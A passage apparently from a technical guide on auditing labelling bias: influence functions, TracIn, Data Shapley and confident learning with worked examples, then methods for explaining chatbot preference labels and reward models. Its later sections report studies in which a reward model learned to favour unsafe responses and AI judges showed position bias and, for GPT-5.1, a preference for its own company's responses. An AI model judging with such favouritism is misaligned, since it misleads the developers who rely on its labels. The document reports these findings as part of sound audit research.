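L is the loss, which measures how badly the model's output fits a label. ∇L(j) is the gradient of the loss on j, a list of the rates at which the loss rises as each model parameter increases. ∇L(k) is the same for k, and the raised T turns this list from a column into a row so that the multiplication produces a single number. H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, H, which is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. H measures how sharply that loss curves around the trained parameters, and therefore how strongly the rest of the data limit changes to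 them.

The formula takes three steps to derive:

1. Training ends where the average loss is lowest, so the average gradient there is zero.
2. Giving j a small extra weight ε adds ε∇L(j) to the gradient, and the parameters shift by some amount Δ until the total is zero again. For a small shift, the average gradient changes by about HΔ. So HΔ + ε∇L(j) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(j).
3. The shift changes the loss on k by about ∇L(k)ᵀΔ. Dividing by ε gives the influence score.

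The minus sign appears because training moves the parameters against j's gradient, which lowers the loss on j. If this also lowers the loss on k, the score is negative and j is helpful. If the score is positive, more weight on j would raise the loss on k, so j is harmful. Jørgensen and colleagues leave the minus sign out of their formula for the parameter shift but include it in their final formula. Some other papers use positive scores for helpful examples, so auditors should check the convention before sorting examples by score.

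A very small model shows the formula at work. It predicts the same number θ for every example, and its loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is the label. The five training labels are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the 1 is wrong. Training sets θ to the mean, 0.2. The gradient is θ − y, which is 0.2 for each correct label and −0.8 for the wrong one, and H is 1. A trusted test example with the label 0 also has a gradient of 0.2, so the scores are

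wrong label: −0.2 × (−0.8) = +0.16

each correct label: −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04

Removing an example is the same as changing its weight by −1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The predicted change in test loss from removing the wrong label is therefore −0.2 × 0.16 = −0.032. Retraining without it gives θ = 0 and lowers the test loss from 0.02 to 0, a true change of only −0.02. The estimate is too large because it is linear and the loss is curved. It still ranks the wrong label first, which is what an auditor needs.

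The ranking is reliable only if the test label is correct. If the same annotators had also mislabelled the test example as 1, its gradient would be −0.8, the wrong training label would score −0.64, and each correct one would score +0.16. The audit would then flag the four correct labels for rechecking. The test labels should therefore come from a trusted set.

### Relabelled digits and X-rays

Jørgensen and colleagues planted errors in two image datasets to test whether they could find them using influence scores. They kept 5,842 fours and 5,949 nines from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and relabelled a random 20% of the nines as fours. They then trained a network with three convolutional layers on these images. To make the Hessian manageable, they kept only its diagonal, ignoring interactions between parameters. They then averaged each training image's influence over all the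 test images the network misclassified.

A threshold of 0.5 on this average flagged almost 90% of the relabelled nines and 0.40% of the other images. That is about 1,071 relabelled nines and 42 other images, so 96% of the flagged images were mislabelled. For one misclassified nine, the ten most harmful training images were all relabelled nines.

The second dataset, CheXpert, contains chest X-rays. The task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The researchers changed 20% of the positive labels to negative. They used ResNet18, a pretrained network with 11 million trainable parameters, and computed the Hessian for its last layer only. The relabelled X-rays tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled ones also scored high. In the one case the researchers illustrate, three of the ten most harmful X-rays were relabelled, and some of the other seven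 contained odd patterns or artifacts.

Jørgensen and colleagues consider three wrongly labelled X-rays in a top ten meaningful because only 20% of the labels were wrong. But if each X-ray in a top ten has a 20% chance of being wrongly labelled, three or more will appear by chance about 32% of the time. The true base rate was lower, since the researchers changed 20% of the positive labels rather than of all labels. If half of the X-rays were positive, the base rate was 10%, and three or more would appear by chance about 7% of the time. A single example is weak evidence in either case. The average scores are better evidence that the method detected something, though not enough to separate wrong labels from right ones.

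The researchers suggest that the network may not have learned the X-rays well, partly because they kept only one scan per patient, and that using only the last layer may have made the scores less reliable. The experiment does not show which mattered more.

Even the MNIST result is more favourable than an auditor should expect. The researchers tried several networks and chose the one that label errors harmed most clearly. They flipped labels at random within a class, so a relabelled nine looked like thousands of correctly labelled nines, whereas a prejudiced annotator's errors tend to resemble each other. Their test labels were correct, and they chose the threshold from a plot of known flips, which an auditor does not have.

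### Other ways to rank labels

An auditor without a trusted set can compute each training example's influence on itself, called its self-influence. In the small model above, this is −0.64 for the wrong label and −0.04 for each correct one. The wrong label's self-influence is 16 times as large because nothing else in the data supports that label. Koh and Liang tested this method on 4,147 emails after flipping 10% of the "spam" and "not spam" labels at random. Checking emails in order of self-influence uncovered the flips faster than checking the emails with the highest training loss first, and much faster than checking at random.

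An influential training example may still have a correct label. Koh and Liang used data on 20,000 diabetic patients to train a model to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 3 of the 24 children in the data had returned, but Koh and Liang removed 20 who had not before training the model, which left 3 out of 4. The model then wrongly predicted that many other children would return. Its coefficients made the problem hard to spot, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But influence scores showed that, for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. This traced the error to the biased selection of children, whose labels were correct.

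The Hessian is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. With p parameters, it has p² entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with p³. Koh and Liang avoid building it by approximating the product H⁻¹∇L(k) once for each test example, then taking the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient.

#### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, dropped the Hessian altogether. Their method, TracIn, adds up how much the training steps on j lowered the loss on k. Since few developers record every step, the practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

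TracIn(j, k) = Σ ηₜ ∇Lₜ(j) · ∇Lₜ(k)

The sum runs over the checkpoints t, and ηₜ is the size of the training steps at checkpoint t. Positive scores here mean "helpful". In the small model, one checkpoint at θ = 0.2 with a step size of 1 gives −0.16 for the wrong label and +0.04 for each correct one. These are the same numbers as before with the signs reversed.

The researchers tested self-influence on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class to which a trained model gave the highest probability, which resembles human error more than random relabelling does. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the errors, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and for a third method. Different checkpoints revealed different errors. The ranking from the 30th checkpoint had more mislabelled deer and frogs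 near the top, and the ranking from the 150th had more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. An auditor should therefore use checkpoints from throughout training, which is impossible if the developer saved only the finished model.

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out that TracIn can easily be extended to whole datasets by adding up the scores of their examples. An auditor could likewise add up scores by annotator or dialect. The paper also repeats a warning that unusual examples with very large gradients can receive inflated scores, so a few outliers could dominate such a total.

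#### Data Shapley

*Data Shapley* (2019) applies the rule behind SHAP to training examples instead of input features. An example's value is its average effect on test performance over all the orders in which the examples could be added. If the small model predicts 0 before it has seen any data, adding the wrong label first raises the test loss by 0.5, while adding it last raises the loss by only 0.02. The average increase over all five positions is about 0.15.

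This average covers many situations in which the example might matter, but it requires a lot of retraining. A dataset of 1,000 examples has about 10³⁰¹ subsets, so researchers estimate the average from a sample of them. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) generalises the method by changing how much weight each subset size gets, and reports better detection of mislabelled data. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) excluded Beta Shapley from its tests on datasets of more than 1,000 examples because it became numerically unstable. It reports the best overall detection for its own variant, in a test that flipped 10% of the labels and flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest values. An auditor doesn't know the error rate in advance, so can't set the cut-off this way.

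#### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, need neither gradients nor a trusted set. Their method looks for labels with which a model confidently disagrees:

1. Split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model judges labels it has learned from.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
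3. Flag an example if its probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, take the most probable one.
4. Count the flagged examples for each pair of recorded and suspected labels.

Suppose the threshold is 0.70 for "abusive" and 0.90 for "harmless". A post labelled "harmless" with a 0.75 probability of being abusive is suspect, but a post labelled "abusive" with a 0.80 probability of being harmless is not, because the model gives most harmless posts a higher probability than that. Separate thresholds stop a class the model is generally overconfident about from filling the list of suspect labels.

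The final count can reveal problems with the categories themselves. In ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles carried the label "projectile", which is less specific rather than wrong. On CIFAR-10, however, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged by confident learning did not match the ones people recognised.

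The method's theory assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Labelling bias breaks this assumption, because annotators who misread a dialect mislabel harmless posts in that dialect more often than other harmless posts. An auditor can still apply the method and compare the share of posts it flags in each dialect, but its theoretical guarantees no longer hold.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Main cost |
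|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | The final model and its gradients; trusted test labels, except for self-influence | Approximating the inverse Hessian |
| TracIn | Checkpoints saved during training; trusted test labels, except for self-influence | One gradient per example at each checkpoint |
| Data Shapley | The training procedure and trusted test labels | Retraining on many subsets |
| Confident learning | Recorded labels and predicted probabilities | Training a few models, one for each part of the data |

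Confident learning is usually the sensible place to start because it works with any model that outputs probabilities. Influence functions and TracIn are worth the extra work when an auditor wants to explain a particular mistake.

### Cues that lie between two sentences

Influence scores can also help find artifacts that the hypothesis-only probe misses, such as lexical overlap (the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise). *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) looked for this artifact in a BERT model fine-tuned on 10,000 pairs from MultiNLI. In this paper, a positive score means that a training pair supports the model's prediction, even if that prediction is wrong.

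They first checked whether the scores identified training pairs that influenced the model's predictions. For each test pair, they removed the 10% of training pairs scored as most supportive of the prediction and retrained the model. Its confidence in the prediction fell by 11.6 percentage points on average, whereas removing a random 10% hardly changed it.

If the model relies on overlap, the most influential training pairs should have a lot of it, whether they support the prediction or oppose it. Pairs with scores near zero should have less. Han and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the training pairs:

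overlap ≈ a + b·s + c·s²

Here s is a pair's influence score, and a, b and c are constants. A clearly positive c means that overlap is high at both ends of the ranking. The average c was about 0.0033 for 30 test pairs from HANS, a diagnostic dataset in which every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. For 50 ordinary test pairs it was 0.00065, so overlap seemed to matter much less there. When the researchers added "not" to the hypotheses of the HANS entailment pairs, c for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while c for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027, which suggests that the new word activated a competing cue.

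Han and colleagues caution that finding a cue in the influential pairs is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it. The auditor also has to think of overlap as a possible cue before measuring it. The method is slow. Even with 8 of BERT's 12 layers frozen, scoring the 10,000 training pairs for one test pair took about ten minutes on one graphics card. At that rate, an audit of 1,000 mistakes would take about a week.

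### Accuracy on larger models and real errors

The influence formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks rarely meet either condition. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) measured how accurate the formula is for neural networks by removing training examples one at a time, continuing training, and comparing the actual change in test loss with the predicted change.

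For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters but only 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet50. On CIFAR-10, ResNet50 reached 0.36 for the test image with the highest loss and 0.09 for one with a typical loss. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, often improved the correlation, but not always. With weight decay, the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.97 in a tiny network trained on flower measurements but fell from 0.73 to 0.63 in a VGG13 network on CIFAR-10.

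On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. The standard of comparison was also unreliable here, because training for two more epochs with every image included changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single image. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of groups of examples instead. Han and colleagues' removal test, which worked on BERT, did this by taking out 10% of the data at once. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, say the reason for the fragility is still unclear and re-examine the procedures researchers use to validate the scores.

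An auditor can tolerate some inaccuracy, because wrong labels only have to appear near the top of the list. Basu and colleagues also found that scores were more accurate for the most influential examples than for those further down, which helps the auditor. However, in their small MNIST network the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. Averaging over many mistakes, as Jørgensen and colleagues did, is safer than relying on the list for a single mistake.

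Real errors are harder to find than planted ones. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four well-known datasets in which annotators draw boxes around objects such as cars. Most of the original errors were missing boxes, often for small or partly hidden objects. They then tested three methods for detecting label errors that had done well on artificial errors. All three did worse than a simple list of the objects that a detector had found without a matching label, ranked by the detector's confidence. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the list had an average precision of 0.38, and the best of the three methods had 0.26. On KITTI, a set of street scenes, the figures were 0.60 and 0.30. None of the three is an influence method, but the same caution applies to Jørgensen and colleagues' results on randomly flipped labels.

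#### Large language models

A gradient has one entry per parameter, so for a language model with 7 billion parameters, the gradient of a single training example takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Storing the gradients of 100,000 examples would take 1.4 petabytes. Researchers therefore compress the gradients or use only some of the layers, as Garima and colleagues did on smaller networks. Others replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix. Jørgensen and colleagues cite Grosse and colleagues' 2023 work on language models as an example, and say this only somewhat preserves accuracy.

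These compromises remain in 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research published in November, notes that TracIn does not need the inverse Hessian but warns that using only selected checkpoints may make its estimates less accurate. In February, Jørgensen and colleagues described the use of influence functions to detect labelling bias as largely unexplored. Their models were small image classifiers, so their detection rates do not indicate how well an auditor would do with a large language model. Confident learning avoids the problem of gradient size because it needs only the model's probabilities for each label.

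### When all of a group's labels are biased

These methods look for labels that conflict with the rest of the data. They can find a few mislabelled posts in a dialect by comparing them with similar posts that are labelled correctly. But if annotators mislabel every post in the dialect, no correctly labelled posts remain for comparison, and a model that can recognise the dialect learns to apply the wrong labels to it.

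The small model shows how the signal disappears. Suppose its five examples form a group that a larger model fits separately. All five should be labelled 0, but annotators label some of them 1. The table shows the absolute value of each self-influence score and the results for a trusted example labelled 0.

| Wrong labels | Prediction | Self-influence, wrong label | Self-influence, correct label | Influence of a wrong label on the trusted example | Loss on the trusted example |
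|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0 | none left | 0 | 0.50 |

Once more than half of the labels are wrong, the correct ones have the highest self-influence, so an auditor who flipped the top-scoring labels would make the remaining correct ones wrong. Using the trusted example prevents this reversal, but its influence scores drop to zero when all five labels are wrong, because the model then fits every training label perfectly and all their gradients vanish. Yet the loss on the trusted example is highest in this case. An auditor with trusted labels should therefore check the model's errors on each group before computing influence scores.

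Removing one example at a time fails for a similar reason. Garima and colleagues point out that deleting one of several near copies has little effect, even if the copies are influential together. TracIn can do better with a trusted example, because it also uses checkpoints from before the model fitted the labels. At a checkpoint where θ was 0.5, each of the five wrong labels would score −0.25, which indicates that it is harmful.

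*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in a full-sized network. In segmentation, annotators mark which pixels belong to an object. The researchers used 30,000 pictures of faces, left the men's outlines unchanged, and shrank the outlines in a chosen share of the women's pictures. They then applied confident learning to each pixel. The error rate is the number of suspect pixels divided by the area covered by either the recorded or the suspected outline.

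The audit worked with moderate bias. When the researchers shrank half of the women's outlines, the suspected error rate rose from 3.1% to 15.0% for women and stayed around 3% for men. The audit also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small. The signal weakened with more bias. The table shows the suspected error rate for all the pictures alongside a check that only the experimenters could make, which compares the model's predictions for women with the original outlines.

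| Women's outlines shrunk | Suspected errors, from the recorded labels | Women's error rate, from the original outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.13% | 2.33% |
| 25% | 5.10% | 2.72% |
| 50% | 7.56% | 6.96% |
| 75% | 6.15% | 15.44% |
| 100% | 3.06% | 18.44% |

When every woman's outline was shrunk, the audit reported hardly more errors than in the unaltered data. Ordinary accuracy figures were also misleading. As the biased share rose from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap between men and women appeared to narrow from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points measured against the recorded outlines, but it grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points measured against the original ones.

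The distance between the network's average inner activations for men and for women kept rising, from 7.5 without bias to 16.8 at 50% bias and 19.0 at 100%. The network separated the groups more sharply because it had to treat them differently to match the labels. An auditor cannot easily use this distance as a test, though, because the groups may also differ in appearance and there is no unbiased version of the network to compare with. In a set of cell images, for example, the researchers had tinted one group's pictures, and the tint alone made the groups perfectly separable.

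A high suspected error rate for one group is ambiguous as well. In one set of skin lesion photographs, before the researchers altered anything, the rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin. The annotators may have outlined lesions on darker skin less accurately, or those lesions may have been harder for the model to outline.

Leaving the suspect group out of training can restore the missing conflict between a model's predictions and the labels. In a smaller experiment with half of the women's outlines shrunk, Parikh and colleagues trained a model on 2,949 pictures of men only. Compared with this model's predictions, the women's recorded outlines were missing a net 13.3% of their area. Compared with the predictions of a model trained on both groups, they were missing only 2.0%. The method assumes that the men's labels are sound and that the same rule applies to both groups.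 The second assumption is reasonable for the outline of a face but not for swearing, which can mean different things in different dialects.

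## Explaining the preference labels used to train language models

Developers often train chatbots on preference labels, which record only which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator thought was better. Unlike a label such as "abusive", the choice doesn't show what property the annotator was judging. She may have picked a response because it was correct, or because it was longer or agreed with her. An auditor has to find out which properties of the responses predict the choices before judging whether any of them is a bias.

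### How a small habit becomes a large one

Developers often use preference data to train a reward model, which gives every response a score r. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose that, between two otherwise equal responses, annotators choose the one with a bulleted list 55% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best by scoring the response with the list higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

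The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring responses without straying too far from its original behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates:

new probability of a response ∝ original probability · e^(β · r)

A larger β puts more weight on the score. If β is 10, the advantage of 0.20 multiplies the odds of a list by about 7.4, so a model that used lists in 10% of its responses would then use them in 45%. If β is 20, it would use them in 86%, even though the annotators were almost indifferent to lists.

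A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so its scores can also reflect preferences that no annotator expressed. One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one from Google's Gemma and one from Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored versions of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found a similar split among ten leading reward models. On positive prompts, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. An explanation of a reward model may therefore reflect its pretraining rather than the labels, so it is safer for auditors to explain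 the labels directly.

### Finding features without naming them first

Movva and colleagues, whose search for features of chatbot responses came up earlier, do this with a sparse autoencoder. Their method has four steps:

1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract response B's embedding from response A's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, with an average of four active for each pair. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
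3. Show a language model five pairs with high values for a feature and ask what distinguishes the responses. Then give the proposed name to a second language model, which marks the response that fits it better in 300 other pairs. Keep the name only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the annotators' choices from the feature.

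The regression is

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ turns the sum into a probability. (This β is a regression coefficient, unrelated to the one above.) Annotators often prefer longer responses, so without the length term, anything typical of long responses would look popular. The control also has a cost. If annotators like a response because it is thorough, the length term may absorb part of that preference.

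The researchers convert each coefficient into a change in win rate. This is the chance that response A wins when it has more of the feature, minus its chance when response B has more, at the same difference in length. A change of −31 points therefore means that the response with more of the feature wins roughly 35% of the time and the other response wins 65%.

The sparse autoencoder is useful because the raw numbers in an embedding are hard to name. On average over seven datasets, 19.6 of its 32 features received a name that passed the check, compared with 4.9 for principal component analysis, an older way of summarising data. But the average correlation between a feature's values and the second model's marks was 0.33, so a name covers only part of what activates its feature. Movva and colleagues advise using the names as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values.

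Using only 32 features can also merge or omit rare patterns. On one dataset, a version with 128 features produced 72 that were distinct and nameable, compared with 24 for the standard version, although a larger share of the 128 were redundant. An auditor looking for an unusual habit should probably try the larger version too.

### What a dataset can measure

The first three steps do not use the annotators' choices. They identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways the two responses in a pair tend to differ. Expressed preferences are the features that also predict which response annotators choose. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the dataset cannot show whether annotators like formality, so an audit will find no bias for or against it.

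How the responses in a preference dataset differ depends on where they came from. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses to each prompt, with instructions to express diverse values. These responses are more uniform in style but differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

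Before paying anyone to label the data, a developer can check whether the paired responses differ in the feature being studied. A study of how annotators treat a dialect, for example, needs some pairs in which only one response uses the dialect.

### What annotators chose

Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. They then tested how well the features predicted annotators' choices on five datasets, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing would score 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices.

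The average combines very different results across datasets. On LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots' responses to their own prompts, the features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF, a collection of helpful and harmful dialogues from Anthropic, they achieved only 30%. An auditor of HH-RLHF who read only the list of features would miss most of what a reward model can learn from the labels. This may be partly because the features describe the responses without the prompt.

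Some Community Alignment annotators had also written why they preferred a response. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether the explanation mentioned any of the four active features. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The test ignored direction, so an explanation that praised a response for discussing AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The result is therefore evidence that the features concern things annotators notice, but not that the method correctly identifies what they like and dislike. Annotators' stated reasons are also an unreliable guide to their actual reasons, as the stocking experiment showed.

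The table gives some of the expressed preferences.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
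| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

LMArena users vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators vote against responses that go along with violent requests. Developers commonly mix several preference datasets, and a model trained on both of these would receive conflicting signals.

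An average can also hide disagreement between annotators. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate coefficient for each person. The coefficients for preferring prose to lists had a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. If they follow a bell curve, nearly a fifth of annotators prefer prose, which is close to the researchers' own estimate of 18%. A reward model trained on everyone's choices would still push the language model towards lists.

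#### Why the sustainability result misleads

The change of −34 points may reflect environmental advice that didn't fit the prompt. When Movva and colleagues read the Community Alignment pairs, they found that sustainability was often irrelevant to what the person had asked. One person had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting clothes or buying them second-hand. Another wanted to build a first website and received advice on hosting companies that use renewable energy. General hostility to such advice is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning.

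The annotators may simply have preferred responses that answered the question. The instruction to express diverse values probably caused the model to mention sustainability where nobody asked about it. Even if every annotator chose sensibly, a reward model could learn to penalise the subject everywhere, including in conversations about energy policy.

Irrelevance may explain only part of the effect, because the size of the effect also varied with annotators' politics and country. An auditor could separate irrelevance from annotators' views by estimating the effect only on prompts where sustainability is relevant. If the effect disappears, the dataset needs more examples like these. If it remains, the annotators' views are a more likely cause.

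The same caution applies to every row of the table, because Movva and colleagues present the features as correlates of the choices, not proven causes.

### Flipping the labels on refusals

The result for refusals on LMArena had a more worrying explanation. In the pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature, one response refused a toxic request and the other complied, and users overwhelmingly voted for the one that complied. Users also preferred sexual content, even after controlling for refusals.

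To test a simple correction, Movva and colleagues ranked the pairs by the refusal feature, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the highest-ranked pairs, and retrained a reward model with 3 billion parameters. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25% accuracy, the model scored 8.9% without the correction, so it had learned to favour unsafe responses. With 1,000 swapped pairs, it scored 46.2%. Its results on other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original margin of error.

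This is good evidence that the feature located labels with a large effect on the reward model. It does not show how a chatbot trained with that reward model would behave, and the corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The researchers also flipped labels by feature value, without having anyone re-judge the pairs. One of their examples is a request for a comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints at having eaten the other passengers, and developers could reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should refuse to write it.

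The original labels were not exactly errors. LMArena users wrote the prompts themselves, so they unsurprisingly preferred a response that did what they asked. Their votes may accurately record what they wanted but still be a poor proxy for what a developer wants the chatbot to do, just as medical costs were a poor proxy for patients' needs.

The votes also determine LMArena's public ranking of chatbots. After the researchers flipped the same 1,000 labels, the ratings of 16 of 30 chatbots changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

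### Asking a language model for principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, describe preferences without a sparse autoencoder. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles and a language model uses it to judge responses. The inverse method starts from the judgements and looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce them:

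1. Show a language model one pair and the annotator's choice, and ask for principles that could explain the choice. Repeat this for many pairs.
2. Group similar principles by their embeddings.
3. Keep one principle from each group.
4. Ask a language model which response each principle favours in each pair, or whether the principle is irrelevant.
5. Keep the principles that agree with the annotators' choices most often, after subtracting the cases where they disagree.

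A language model might propose principles it already agrees with, whatever the data contain. To check this, the researchers reversed every choice in a dataset of 648 pairs, generated principles from half of it and tested them on the other half. A language model using the principles matched 61% of the reversed choices, compared with 34% for one that picked the response it judged better. The method can therefore describe preferences the language model does not share, though far from completely.

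To look for biases, the researchers generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. In the table, "agreement" is the share of relevant pairs in which the annotator's choice fits the principle. Chatbot Arena is LMArena's former name.

| Principle: prefer the response that… | Chatbot Arena: agreement | Chatbot Arena: relevant pairs | PRISM: agreement | PRISM: relevant pairs |
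|---|---|---|---|---|
| is too long | 57.1% | 97.1% | 57.7% | 96.9% |
| uses a numbered list | 62.3% | 45.5% | 71.6% | 17.7% |
| takes a definite stance without nuance | 57.1% | 11.4% | 49.1% | 31.2% |
| puts neutrality above information | 40.8% | 10.2% | 58.0% | 46.2% |

Even 57% agreement can matter, because the first principle applies to almost every pair and training can amplify a preference of that size. The percentages do not control for length, so part of the preference for numbered lists may be a preference for longer responses.

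Findeis and colleagues state that their work does not show causality. Several lists of principles may fit the same choices equally well, and none of them has to match what the annotators were thinking.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using the top ten features and top ten principles for each dataset. When they controlled for length, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted annotators' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The inverse method also missed the preference for unsafe responses on LMArena. Although they were evaluating their own method, they report that each method found predictors the other missed. When they tested both sets together on a safety dataset called PKU, eight of the principles remained significant, compared with four of their features.

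The inverse method is more practical for very small samples. Findeis and colleagues used it on individual Chatbot Arena users who had made only 9 and 12 choices, too few to check the resulting principles on unseen pairs. A sparse autoencoder needs far more data, but it can find patterns that are not apparent in any single pair.

### When a language model assigns the labels

Many developers now have a language model choose between responses because it costs less than paying people. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, applied Movva and colleagues' method to three models acting as judges: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models labelled 27,734 pairs of responses that people had already labelled, taken from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM.

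Each judge agreed with the human choices on 68% to 71% of pairs and with the other judges on about 82%. The judges therefore share some preferences that people do not, and a majority vote of the three would keep those preferences.

The researchers put the responses in random order, and people chose the second one almost exactly half of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 61.2% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Gemini 52.1%. A developer can detect this position bias without an explanation method, by counting how often the model chooses each position, and can reduce it by showing each pair in both orders.

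The sparse autoencoder analysis showed differences in the content that judges and people preferred. All three judges favoured concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. For responses that fulfil harmful requests, the change in win rate was about six points lower for Claude and GPT-5.1 than for people. A developer worried about LMArena users' votes might welcome this difference. Whether it counts as a bias depends on the standard the labels are meant to meet.

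GPT-5.1 also chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where only GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI response, the feature for harmful requests was active. Some of the gap may therefore be due to how different companies' models handle those requests, rather than to favouritism.

The researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.1 on Reddit questions about law and academia. The model was more cautious than Reddit users about legal self-help such as lawsuits and surveillance equipment, and it preferred longer, more formal academic advice. However, it agreed with the users on only about 30% of pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. Real differences in taste could explain this, but so could accidentally reversing one set of labels, which would turn 70% agreement, the level on the main dataset, into 30%. Such an error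 should be ruled out before anyone relies on these findings.

The named features also leave much of the judges' choices unexplained, predicting them with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. Features from a network trained on the choices themselves reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of those 32 features had names that passed the check.

### Explaining the reward model

An auditor without access to the preference data may still be able to run the reward model and apply attribution methods to it. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to reward models trained on HH-RLHF and concluded that the scores depend more on safe and supportive framing in context than on isolated keywords. A list of influential words would therefore be a poor summary of what these models reward.

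Two other methods from 2026 describe a possible preference in words and test it by editing responses. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (a different Wang from the one behind *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*), have a language model read responses with their scores and suggest properties that the reward model might favour. Other language models rewrite responses to add or remove each property while changing as little else as possible. The average change in score is

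R(A) = average of [r(response with A) − r(response without A)]

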